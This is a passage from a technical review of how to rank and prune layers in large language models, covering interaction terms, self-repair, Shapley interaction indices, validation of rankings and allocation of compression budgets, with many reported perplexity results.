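They also checked whether the interaction arises in the final step, when the loss is computed from the model's output. A token's logit is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Because the loss is a curved function of the logits, two changes together could raise it by more than the sum of their separate increases, even if their effects on the logits added up. Those effects did not add up, as the joint change in logits differed from the sum of the separate changes by 50% to 70%. The part of the pair term due to curvature was also +0.24 for distant groups, whose total pair term is about zero, so curvature can't explain why the interaction fades with distance.

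Another possibility is that nearby layers do similar work, so that when one is masked the other can partly replace it, but the evidence is mixed. Su and colleagues compared the outputs of each pair of groups using linear CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of activations are. After allowing for distance, similarity predicted the pair terms in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.36. The correlation was only 0.11 in Qwen3-14B and −0.06 in Gemma, and neither was statistically significant. Neighbouring groups also interact strongly in Gemma, so this kind of similarity can't be the whole cause.

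The remaining candidate explanation, compensation by later layers, predicted the interactions poorly. If later layers rebuild what a missing group would have added, removing a nearby group as well could prevent the rebuilding. The share of the missing output that later layers restored had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the pair terms, against 0.72 for distance. The distance between two groups still predicts their interaction much better than any mechanism tested so far.

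### What a linear repair absorbs

A linear repair changes the interactions because its map is fitted to reproduce the stream after a whole run of missing layers, so it can make up for part of what those layers did jointly. With the most groups removed, the repair lowered the interaction share from 62% to 36% on Qwen3-1.7B, from 66% to 52% on Gemma, from 57% to 28% on Llama and from 25% to 15% on Qwen3-14B. The figures without repair are higher than those in the earlier table, probably because this comparison covers only non-critical groups.

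This reverses the advice about shape. With repair, the best block was the best set of any shape in 9 of 18 cases and within 5% of the best set in 13. The table gives each model's perplexity with the largest number of groups that Su and colleagues removed from it.

| Model | Intact | Best set for plain deletion | Same set, repaired | Best set under repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 6 groups | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
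| Gemma-3-4B, 6 groups | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 6 groups | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 groups | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

Repairing the set chosen for plain deletion made Qwen3-14B worse. It also made Gemma worse with four groups removed, raising perplexity from 46.7 to 50.6. These sets consist of separate runs, and each run has its own map, fitted as if the rest of the network were intact.

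Separate runs still interact after repair. With two groups removed, the sum of the repaired runs' loss increases explained 80% to 90% of the variation between sets. With six removed, it explained at most 44%, and in the worst case it predicted worse than a constant. Su and colleagues tried fitting the later maps on the already repaired network. In one version, this made sets with several runs up to 16% worse, and in another, it made them at most about 5% better.

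The results cover only one kind of repair and are based on perplexity on English text. In 10 of 14 cases, the layer set with the lowest perplexity also had the highest accuracy on question sets, or came within one standard error of it. In the other four, a different layer set was 2 to 7 points more accurate.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, later parts of a network make up for a masked part without retraining. Self-repair explained little of the neighbour interactions above, but it can still lower a single-layer score. The evidence began with *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. The study masked one layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

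One study compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else unchanged. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is masked and later layers are free to respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since masking a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

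When McGrath and colleagues masked an attention layer, later layers reacted in two ways. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would appear to contribute only 0.3.

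Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate for masked parts because of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Chinchilla also compensates but was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important parts of a network may be the ones it compensates for best when they are masked.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define

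self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If masking a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families. It was seldom complete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

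Some of this repair involves no other layer. Masking a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation step scales up everything that is left. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.50. If masking the head makes normalisation scale up the remaining 14.50 by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. It falls by only 0.21, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

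Other kinds of model can also self-repair when a whole layer is skipped. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models that make predictions from tables, and measured prediction quality after each later layer. Performance sometimes dropped sharply where the layer was skipped, then almost recovered by the end. In TabPFN 2.5, it typically didn't recover after an early layer was skipped, which fits the pattern of critical layers near the start of a network.

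### Backups and counterweights

Several 2026 papers argue that much of the effect called "repair" comes from a layer or neuron that already counteracts the main one in the intact model, rather than from a spare part that switches on when the main one fails. Masking the main one leaves nothing to counteract, so the opposing effect disappears too.

The main layer's single-layer score can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. Suppose the value function is the right token's logit, and the main layer raises it by 1. In one model, a backup adds 0.7 only when the main layer is masked. In another, a counterweight subtracts 0.7 only when the main layer is active. Masking the main layer lowers the logit by 0.3 in both models.

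| Measure | With a backup | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit, main layer masked | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall in logit, partner masked | 0 | −0.7 |
| Fall in logit, both masked | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Interaction term | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value, main layer | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Shapley value, partner | 0.35 | −0.35 |

The main layer gets the same scores in both models, but the partner's scores differ because masking an idle backup changes nothing, while masking a counterweight improves the prediction. The main layer's score of 0.3 is exactly how much the prediction worsens when that layer alone is masked. It is too low as a measure of what the layer itself writes, and when the partner is a backup, it badly understates how much the prediction worsens when both are masked.

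Ahmad and colleagues, whose dose measure describes how much of a neuron's signal an intervention removes, argue for the counterweight explanation. A standing counterweight should respond in proportion to the dose throughout, whereas a backup part should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. They tested 81 later neurons and similar units in four models. For 68 of them, the contribution to a true-or-false answer changed with the dose, with a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these moved against the signal. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two unused doses well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

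That is decent evidence against a sudden switch in this task. It is weaker evidence that every such unit opposes the answer in the intact model, because a unit that always supports the answer, but supports it more as the main signal fades, also produces a line with a negative slope. The main tests covered one task and measured the answer at a single token.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of compensation separately. Their task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and they scored the model by the difference between the two names' logits. They masked heads that retrieve the right name and used the identity

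damage = direct effect removed − suppression released − backup response − change from normalisation

Suppression here means that particular heads normally lower the logit of the retrieved name. When ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were masked, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of that and the backup response for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The "backup response" covers any change in the remaining heads and feed-forward layers, so it may include reduced suppression by other components as well as real backups.

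Compensation also depended on model size. The table compares the smallest and largest of six Pythia models when the masked heads had a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits.

| Measure (logits) | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Remaining damage | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | about 1.1 | about 0.2 |

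The small model did slightly better after losing the heads, while the large one recovered less than half of what it lost. Equal masking scores in two models of different sizes therefore don't mean that the masked parts contributed equally. Backup heads still reduced the damage in the large model. When Gupta and colleagues held selected heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond to the masking, the damage grew by about 0.30 logits. These results come from attention heads on one task, and whole layers may behave differently.

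Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that whole layers oppose each other even when the model runs normally. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The cosine between adjacent layers' outputs averages about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors of the same dimension would have a cosine very close to zero. When they removed a layer's output from the residual stream, the next layer's output changed direction, and in early layers it partly replaced what was missing.

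This could lower the single-layer scores in these models. It is unlikely to be the main source of the interactions that Su and colleagues measured, because the correction happens only between adjacent layers and those interactions extend over about ten layers.

### Finding parts that matter only when others are missing

A perfectly idle backup has a single-layer score of zero, the same as a layer that does nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the two can also have identical activations and gradients in the intact model, and differ only once the main part is removed.

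In a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, masking the three heads that mainly supply the right name lowers its lead over the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Masking those three along with eight backup heads that researchers had already identified for this task does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

The method of Gong and colleagues is to mask the known main set S, then mask each other part u as well, and check how much more it matters than before. In the notation for loss increases, the change in u's effect is

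[c(S ∪ {u}) − c(S)] − c(u) = Σ μ(R ∪ {u}), over all non-empty subsets R of S

Computing the left side requires two masked models for each candidate u, plus one with only S masked, yet it includes every interaction between u and the members of S, however large the group. The method applies this to changes in all the model's logits and compares the size of u's effect before and after masking S.

They then tested whether the eight known backups ranked above the other 133 heads. A random backup ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head masking and 67% for the best of the other scores computed on the intact model. When they instead began by masking three unrelated heads, which did similar damage, the figure was only 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the original heads specifically.

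The same procedure works for layers. An analyst who already has the single-layer scores of a 32-layer model and suspects that layer 12 has a backup can keep layer 12 masked and score the other 31 again, which takes 31 more runs. Layers whose scores rise sharply shouldn't be removed along with layer 12.

### Interaction indices

Shapley values divide each joint effect among the layers, so the ranking doesn't show which layers shared it. In the earlier four-layer example, A is critical, B and C can replace each other, and D always adds 0.2. B and C each have a Shapley value of 0.35, but those values don't show that the two shouldn't be removed together. An interaction index gives each pair of layers a separate number.

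The simplest index is the pair term μ(i, j), which compares masking both layers with masking each one in an otherwise intact model. The Shapley interaction index averages that comparison over all the other layers' masks. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula, which goes back to Grabisch and Roubens in 1999:

φ_ij = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

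The sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither i nor j. A positive value means the two layers contribute more together than separately, and a negative value means they duplicate each other. The index below is computed from loss increases, which reverses the sign, so layers that duplicate each other have a positive index.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another version, the Shapley–Taylor index, which extends the Shapley axioms to groups up to a chosen size. When that size is two, the index keeps the single-layer scores as they are and divides each larger term equally among the pairs inside it.

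| Pair | Pair term μ | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.1 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| A and C | −0.1 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| D and any other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three versions identify B and C as the pair not to mask together. Their values differ because they handle the joint term of −0.3 for A, B and C differently. The Shapley–Taylor pair values sum to 0.3 and the single-layer scores sum to 4.4. Together they give 4.7, the loss increase from masking every layer, so Shapley–Taylor is the natural choice for dividing up the total. An engineer who will remove exactly two layers should use μ, because c(i) + c(j) + μ(i, j) is the actual loss increase from masking both.

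*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) ranks heads by their own term plus half of their pair terms. Its value function is the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, which measures how varied the patterns are, not how well the model performs. In the paper's general formula, each pair term is the negative of the information the two heads share, but the calculation makes it positive. Because of this sign error, duplicated heads gain credit when they should lose it. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when random heads were removed. The ranking therefore has some practical value, but this result doesn't show that the scores approximate Shapley values for performance.

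### Where pair terms fail

An analyst can also use a table of pairs to predict the effect of masking larger sets. The prediction for a set is the sum of its single-layer scores and all its pair terms, so it ignores interactions among three or more layers. This makes it very inaccurate for critical layers. In the earlier example, masking one or more critical layers raises the loss by 8 nats in total, so every pair term is −8.

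| Critical layers masked | Actual loss increase | Pairwise prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 − 8 = 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 − 24 = 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 − 48 = −16 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 − 80 = −40 |

This prediction implies that removing three critical layers doesn't change the loss and that removing five lowers it by 40 nats, which is impossible. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of layers, and the prediction leaves out the positive terms for larger groups, which would cancel the excess from the pair terms. A search for the lowest predicted loss will therefore select for removal the layers the model can't work without.

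Su and colleagues found this failure in real models. The sets that the pairwise model picked had perplexities 189 to 226,000 times those of the best sets, which is 5.2 to 12.3 nats more loss. Excluding critical groups from the search removes the worst errors, but even then the pair terms leave a quarter to a half of the interaction unexplained when only three groups are missing. The loss of any set chosen this way therefore still has to be measured directly.

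## Testing a layer ranking before relying on it

Ranking 32 layers can take hours, but measuring the loss of one pruned model takes about a second, so there is little reason to rely on an untested ranking. The analyst can repeat the estimate under changed conditions and check whether the layers stay in the same order. Even a perfectly stable ranking can be wrong about which layers to remove, so the analyst also needs to delete layers, in ranked order and in small sets, and measure the resulting loss.

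### Repeating the estimate

The first repeat uses newly sampled masks on the same text, and the second uses the same masks on new text. The estimate needs more masks if the layer ranking changes with new masks, and more text if it changes only with new text.

A rank correlation over all the layers is a poor way to compare the results. Spearman's formula for n layers is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

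where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks. Suppose two estimates for 32 layers agree exactly on the top 20 and put the lowest 12 in random order. The expected sum of d² is 286, so ρ is about 0.95, which looks excellent. But an engineer who cuts the six lowest layers would find that the two rankings share only three of those six on average. It is better to count how many of the k lowest layers the two rankings share and compare that with k²/n, the number expected by chance.

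Even a high count can be misleading. Ding and colleagues estimate layer scores with a small network trained on sampled masks. They repeated their method on Llama 2 7B with different calibration text and different numbers of masks, removing the 12 lowest-scoring layers each time.

| Run | Layers shared with the main run | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Main run: 10 BookCorpus samples, 8,000 masks | 12 | 38.1 |
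| 10 C4 samples | 11 | 38.1 |
| 10 WikiText samples | 11 | 52.1 |
| 50 BookCorpus samples | 10 | 52.1 |
| 100 BookCorpus samples | 10 | 61.9 |
| 3,000 masks | 11 | 46.0 |
| 5,000 masks | 10 | 54.6 |
| 10,000 masks | 11 | 43.9 |
| 15,000 masks | 11 | 43.9 |

The rankings agree well compared with the 4.5 shared layers expected by chance, but perplexity across the nine runs ranges from 38 to 62, with a median of 46.0. The main run, which supplies the paper's headline result, ties for the lowest perplexity.

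More calibration text made the result worse, which Ding and colleagues attributed to the small network overfitting noise in larger and more varied samples. The lists of removed layers suggest another reason. All nine sets include layers 21, 23, 24 and 25. The four sets with perplexity above 50 also include layer 22, which completes a run of five, while the five sets without it all stay at 46 or below. Perplexity on C4 splits the same way. Removing neighbouring layers together usually raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, and ranking layers by individual scores does nothing to keep the removed layers apart. Layer 22 evidently scores close to the cut-off, so a small change in its score can determine whether all five layers are removed. With WikiText samples, the only change was that layer 22 replaced layer 9, and the loss rose by 0.31 nats.

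*All for 1-Bit*, which uses Shapley values to decide how much storage each layer gets, varied the random seed and the size of the calibration set, from 32 to 512 samples. The compressed model's perplexity stayed within a narrow range. This suggests that the compressed model is stable, but it doesn't test the ranking, because a small error in a score only shifts a little storage between layers, whereas with deletion it can change which layer is removed. The paper's results levelled off at about 60 random orders, where the standard error of a layer's value is still 13% of the standard deviation of its contributions. That may be precise enough for dividing storage, but not for separating layers with similar scores.

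### Changing the substitute and the loss

The next check is to replace masked layers with their mean outputs instead of skipping them, and to recompute the scores with a different value function. A layer that drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom under mean replacement is probably similar to the constant layer in the earlier example. In that case neither ranking is wrong, but "this layer is important" is too vague a conclusion.

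*Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models* (Hu, Xu and Zhan, 2026) describes a useful second measure, the cosine similarity between the model's logits before and after a block is deleted, using only the largest logits. This measures how far the predictions move, whether or not they were right. If removing a layer improves some predictions and spoils others, the mean loss can stay almost the same even though the predictions change a lot.

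Hu and colleagues motivate their score with a disagreement between SLEB and perplexity, which they take as a weakness of loss-based scores. SLEB, a greedy search that deletes one block at a time and rescores the rest, rated blocks 9 and 25 as fairly important, but removing them barely raised perplexity. However, Hu and colleagues also describe SLEB's score as the change in loss, which must rank blocks in the same order as perplexity on the same tokens. The disagreement probably comes from different text samples or some detail of the calculation. An analyst who sees a mismatch like this should compare both measures on identical text before concluding that either is flawed.

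The same paper has a light repair that can serve as another substitute. After deleting a block, it adjusts the output x of each later block to

A(x) = (σ/σ̂)(x − μ̂) + μ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that output in the intact model, and μ̂ and σ̂ are the same quantities in the pruned one. This needs no training and only two extra numbers per block. If a layer's score falls sharply with the correction, much of the original damage came from later blocks receiving activations of the wrong size. The correction restores only the overall mean and spread, so a score that stays high could still include other kinds of off-distribution damage.

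### Deleting layers in ranked order

The most informative test is to delete the lowest-ranked layer, then the lowest two, and so on, measuring the loss each time on text not used for the ranking. A plot of these losses should also include the losses from deleting layers in random orders, in order of single-layer score, and in the order chosen by greedy search. For deleting up to 12 of 32 layers, greedy search takes 318 runs, 20 random orders take 240, and the tested ranking and the single-layer ranking take 12 each. At 1.1 seconds per run, all of this takes about 11 minutes.

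If three of the 32 layers are critical, a random set of 12 includes at least one of them 77% of the time, and the model breaks. Any ranking that puts those three layers at the top will therefore look good compared with random orders. Drawing the random orders only from the non-critical layers makes the test much harder.

A ranking has failed if its curve runs close to the random ones. If it beats random orders but lies above the greedy curve, the ranking is informative, but greedy search is the better way to choose layers. A sudden jump in the curve usually means the last deletion removed the only remaining layer in a group whose members could substitute for one another.

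Ding and colleagues report four points on such a curve for several models. The table gives WikiText perplexity.

| Model and method | 3 removed | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Ding and colleagues | 14.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, greedy search (SLEB) | 14.2 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, single-layer baseline | 16.7 | 36.4 | 82.0 | 304.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, Ding and colleagues | 18.6 | 25.4 | 45.3 | 304.5 |
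| Llama 3 8B, greedy search (SLEB) | 20.4 | 33.6 | 63.8 | 126.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, single-layer baseline | 20.7 | 79.4 | 5,928 | 15,139 |

With 12 layers removed from Llama 2 7B, the lead over greedy search is 0.42 nats. Eight of the nine runs above beat greedy search's 58.1, so the lead is probably real but smaller than that. Greedy search also removed all of layers 21 to 25, which may explain part of its loss.

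Ding and colleagues' method also gave lower perplexities than greedy search when they zeroed 10%, 18%, 27% or 36% of the weights in Llama 2 7B and then removed 12 layers. Its perplexities were 52.9, 53.7, 41.8 and 59.7, against 59.0, 59.6, 189.5 and 75.7 for greedy search. Perplexity doesn't rise steadily with the share of weights zeroed, so both methods depend a good deal on luck when removing this many layers.

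On Llama 3 8B, the order reverses at 12 layers, but only on WikiText. Ding's method still had lower perplexity on PTB, a collection of newspaper text (173.5 against 190.6), and on C4 (65.9 against 90.0). Its WikiText perplexity of 304.5 is odd, because in every other result for deleted blocks in the comparison, perplexity is lower on WikiText than on PTB. It could be a real failure on one kind of text or a mistake in the table. On Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, the two methods were almost level at 12 layers (67.9 against 65.9).

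The single-layer baseline is weak. On Llama 2 7B it removed layers 18 to 29 as one block. Even the scores that Ding and colleagues computed from masks with no set numbers of layers, which have almost nothing in common with their main ranking, did better at all four depths and reached 115.6 at 12 layers. It also isn't clear that the baseline uses single-layer perplexity, as Ding and colleagues say it does. In their example of such scores, the three lowest-scoring layers are 27, 10 and 11, but the baseline removes 28, 27 and 25 first. The example may come from another model.

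The differences in perplexity also don't carry over fully to accuracy. With 12 layers removed from Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 39.5% for Ding's method, 38.1% for greedy search and 39.1% for ShortGPT, whose perplexity was 158. Ding's method ran 8,000 masked models, while greedy search ran 318. A fairer test would give greedy search the same number of runs, enough for about 25 searches with different early choices.

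### A correct ranking that chooses badly

A more extreme version of the earlier four-layer example leaves out the critical layer A. Masking B or C alone doesn't change the loss, masking both raises it by 2 nats, and masking D always raises it by 0.5 nats. B and C split the 2 nats equally, so the Shapley values of B, C and D are 1, 1 and 0.5.

| Layers removed | Loss increase |
|---|---|
| B or C | 0 |
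| D | 0.5 |
| D and either B or C | 0.5 |
| B and C | 2 |
| All three | 2.5 |

The ranking puts D lowest, so an engineer who has to remove one layer removes D and raises the loss by 0.5 nats, although removing B would not have raised it at all. The Shapley values are exact, so repeating the estimate with more orders or more text would give the same ranking. Only actually deleting a layer would reveal the problem. The values correctly divide the 2.5 nats among the three layers, but that division doesn't show which layer's removal would raise the loss least.

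In this example the order B, D, C would be right for any number of removals, but sometimes no order is. For example, in a network with three neighbouring layers Y, X and Z, in that order, removing X alone might raise the loss by 0.1, and removing Y or Z alone by 0.2. Removing X with either neighbour might raise it by 1.0, but removing Y and Z together by only 0.4. X is then the best single layer to remove, but Y and Z are the best pair, so a ranking that is right for one removal is wrong for two. Greedy search also fails, because it removes X first and can't put it back.

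Ding and colleagues give a real example of this. Removing layer 27 did the least damage to their model, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. Removing 27 and 10 together gave a perplexity of 15.4535, and rescoring the layers after the first removal led to the same pair. Removing 10 and 11 gave a lower perplexity, 15.4279. However, the gain is only 0.0017 nats, and it runs against the usual pattern, in which removing neighbouring layers together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. A different sample of text might well reverse the result.

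### Running small sets exactly

The analyst can find such cases directly by testing every small set. For 32 layers, all 496 pairs take about nine minutes and all 4,960 triples about an hour and a half. For larger sets, the analyst can test all 1,023 combinations of the ten lowest-ranked layers in about 19 minutes, which finds the best set of each size within those ten. A better set could still include layers outside the ten.

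The lowest of a thousand measured losses is partly due to luck, so the set that produced it needs another run on fresh text, alongside the set that the ranking would have chosen. If their losses differ by no more than the measurement noise, the ranking is good enough for this purpose.

Su and colleagues made this comparison on a much larger scale for greedy search and single-layer scores. Without repair, greedy search found the exact optimum in 13 of 20 cases, where a case is one model with a given number of layers or two-layer groups removed. Choosing by single-group scores did far worse on some models, where the excesses of 33% and 581% given in the previous section correspond to 0.29 and 1.92 nats.

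Three of the seven greedy failures resemble the X, Y, Z example. The best removal set kept a group between two removed runs, but greedy search had already removed that group. Su and colleagues therefore tried shifting single removed groups along the network after the search finished. Together with a rule against removing critical groups, this found the best set on every random seed in 16 cases and on some seeds in two more, with about the same amount of computation. They designed the refinement on one of the models they tested, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on others. On Qwen3-14B with three or four groups removed, no single swap improved the greedy result, although a better set existed.

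These results show how far greedy search is from the best possible choice. Ding and colleagues compare their sets only with those of other methods, so we don't know how far their sets are from the best possible ones.

### Dividing a compression budget

Some of the evidence for Shapley rankings comes from methods that keep every layer but compress the low-scoring ones more. Sun and colleagues do this with their window scores and compare it with zeroing the same share of weights in every layer. They use three rules for choosing which weights to zero: magnitude pruning, Wanda, and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

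Their paper lists the same 18.01% improvement for all six Llama 2 results, which can't be right. These changes in perplexity, with 70% of the weights set to zero, are recalculated from the published perplexities.

| Pruning rule | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | −36.8% | −87.4% | −36.3% | −61.3% |
| Wanda | −50.7% | −61.3% | −48.3% | −39.9% |
| SparseGPT | −18.0% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −13.3% |

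The misprints understate four of the six results and overstate two. The SparseGPT row matters most because that rule produces the best pruned models. On Llama 2 7B, perplexity falls from 17.87 to 14.84. Most of the magnitude figures are improvements to ruined models, such as a fall in perplexity from 49,809 to 31,730.

At 50% the advantage nearly disappears for the two better rules. With Wanda on LLaMA-7B, treating all layers alike gives a perplexity of 7.088. The best of three window widths lowers it to 7.061, and the other two raise it slightly, to 7.092 and 7.093. With SparseGPT on OPT-2.7B, the window scores raise perplexity by 7.6%.

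It is also doubtful that the Shapley averaging produces the gains. Sun and colleagues tried a general Shapley estimate without a window on LLaMA-7B at 50%. It gave 7.11 with Wanda and 6.86 with SparseGPT, while equal shares gave 7.09 and 6.87. Their formula for the share of weights to remove from layer t is

ρ_t = ρ − a_t + mean(a)

where ρ is the overall target and a_t runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring layer to 0.2 for the highest. Suppose two of 32 layers score far above the rest. At a target of 70%, those two lose about 51% of their weights and all the others about 71%. Any score that identifies the two critical layers would lead to nearly the same allocation, so the informative comparison would be with single-layer scores.

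*All for 1-Bit* makes that comparison by using different scores to divide the same total storage. The table gives WikiText perplexity.

| Score used to divide the storage | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal shares) | 35.84 | 28.92 |
| Difference between a layer's input and output | 29.67 | 23.38 |
| Size of activations | 27.94 | 21.45 |
| Single-layer loss increase | 25.86 | 19.37 |
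| Shapley method | 22.18 | 16.26 |

Single-layer scores achieve about two thirds of the improvement in loss on LLaMA-3-8B and 70% on Qwen3-8B. The Shapley method lowers the loss by a further 0.15 nats on LLaMA-3-8B and 0.18 on Qwen3-8B. This is the best evidence so far that averaging over coalitions helps in practice. The result makes sense because every layer is compressed at once, so the engineer needs to know a layer's effect when the others are also damaged.

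Some of the extra gain probably comes from the Shapley method also dividing storage among the parts of each layer. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, allocating storage by Shapley values for whole layers lowered perplexity from 30.47 to 25.52. Dividing it within layers as well lowered perplexity to 24.21, and this second step accounts for about a quarter of the total gain in loss. The results also depend on the storage formula, which makes each layer's share proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ controls how unequal the shares are. Doubling every score makes the shares more unequal without changing the ranking. Single-layer scores and Shapley values differ in size, so a fair comparison has to tune τ separately for each.

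### Three different claims

A ranking can suggest that a layer is safe to delete, that it matters to the working model, or that it stores a particular ability. Each claim needs its own evidence. In the B, C and D example, B is safe to delete on its own, but deleting both B and C raises the loss by 2 nats, so B also matters to the working model.

A claim that layers are safe to delete applies to the set as a whole rather than to each layer, and only for a particular use and a particular repair. Retraining can overturn it. Su and colleagues compared two ways of removing eight layers from Llama 3.1 8B, repairing the model in both cases. One method removed the block whose input and output were most similar, and the other searched greedily with the repair in place. Before retraining, perplexity on WikiText was 40.4 for the first model and 22.6 for the second. After 200 steps of light retraining,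 the figures were 29.2 and 21.3, but the first model was more accurate on question sets, at 62.7% against 58.6%. With 15 layers removed from Qwen3-14B, retraining reversed the order in perplexity as well. An engineer who plans to retrain should therefore compare the candidates after retraining.

Whether a layer matters to the working model depends on what happens when that layer alone fails. The single-layer score measures this directly, though it is better to compute it with more than one substitute for the layer. A Shapley value is weaker evidence, because much of it can come from loss changes in models that already no longer work with other layers masked.

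The claim that a layer stores an ability is the hardest to establish. In the earlier MMLU comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the layers chosen on WikiText reduced accuracy almost to chance, while removing the layers chosen by ShortGPT reduced it only slightly. General damage can't explain the difference, because the first model was much better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 22.6 against 39.4. Some of the layers missing from the first model are clearly necessary for MMLU. But they may not store the knowledge, because a layer that retrieves facts stored elsewhere, or passes them to the final position, would be just as necessary.

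The format of a test can also make a model seem to have lost knowledge it still has. After Su and colleagues removed a block of ten layers from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 23.4% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It put only 6% of its probability on the four answer letters and chose A for 80% of the questions, so it may have lost the ability to answer in that format but kept some of the knowledge. Testing the same facts in several formats would help to distinguish lost knowledge from trouble with one format.

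### What to state with a ranking

- The units masked, what replaced them, and any repair or retraining.
- The value function, with the loss of the intact model and, for shares of a total, of the model with every layer masked.
- The calibration text and its length, and the separate text used for testing.
- The number of masks, how many layers they removed and how much weight each size received.
- The standard error of the differences between layers, with ties marked as ties.
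- How many of the k lowest layers two independent estimates share, for the k that the engineer plans to remove.
- The loss after deleting layers in ranked order, next to non-critical random orders, single-layer scores and greedy search, with the number of runs each method used.
- Any setting, such as a window width, chosen by looking at the test results.
- Whether the conclusion is that layers are safe to delete, matter to the working model or store an ability.
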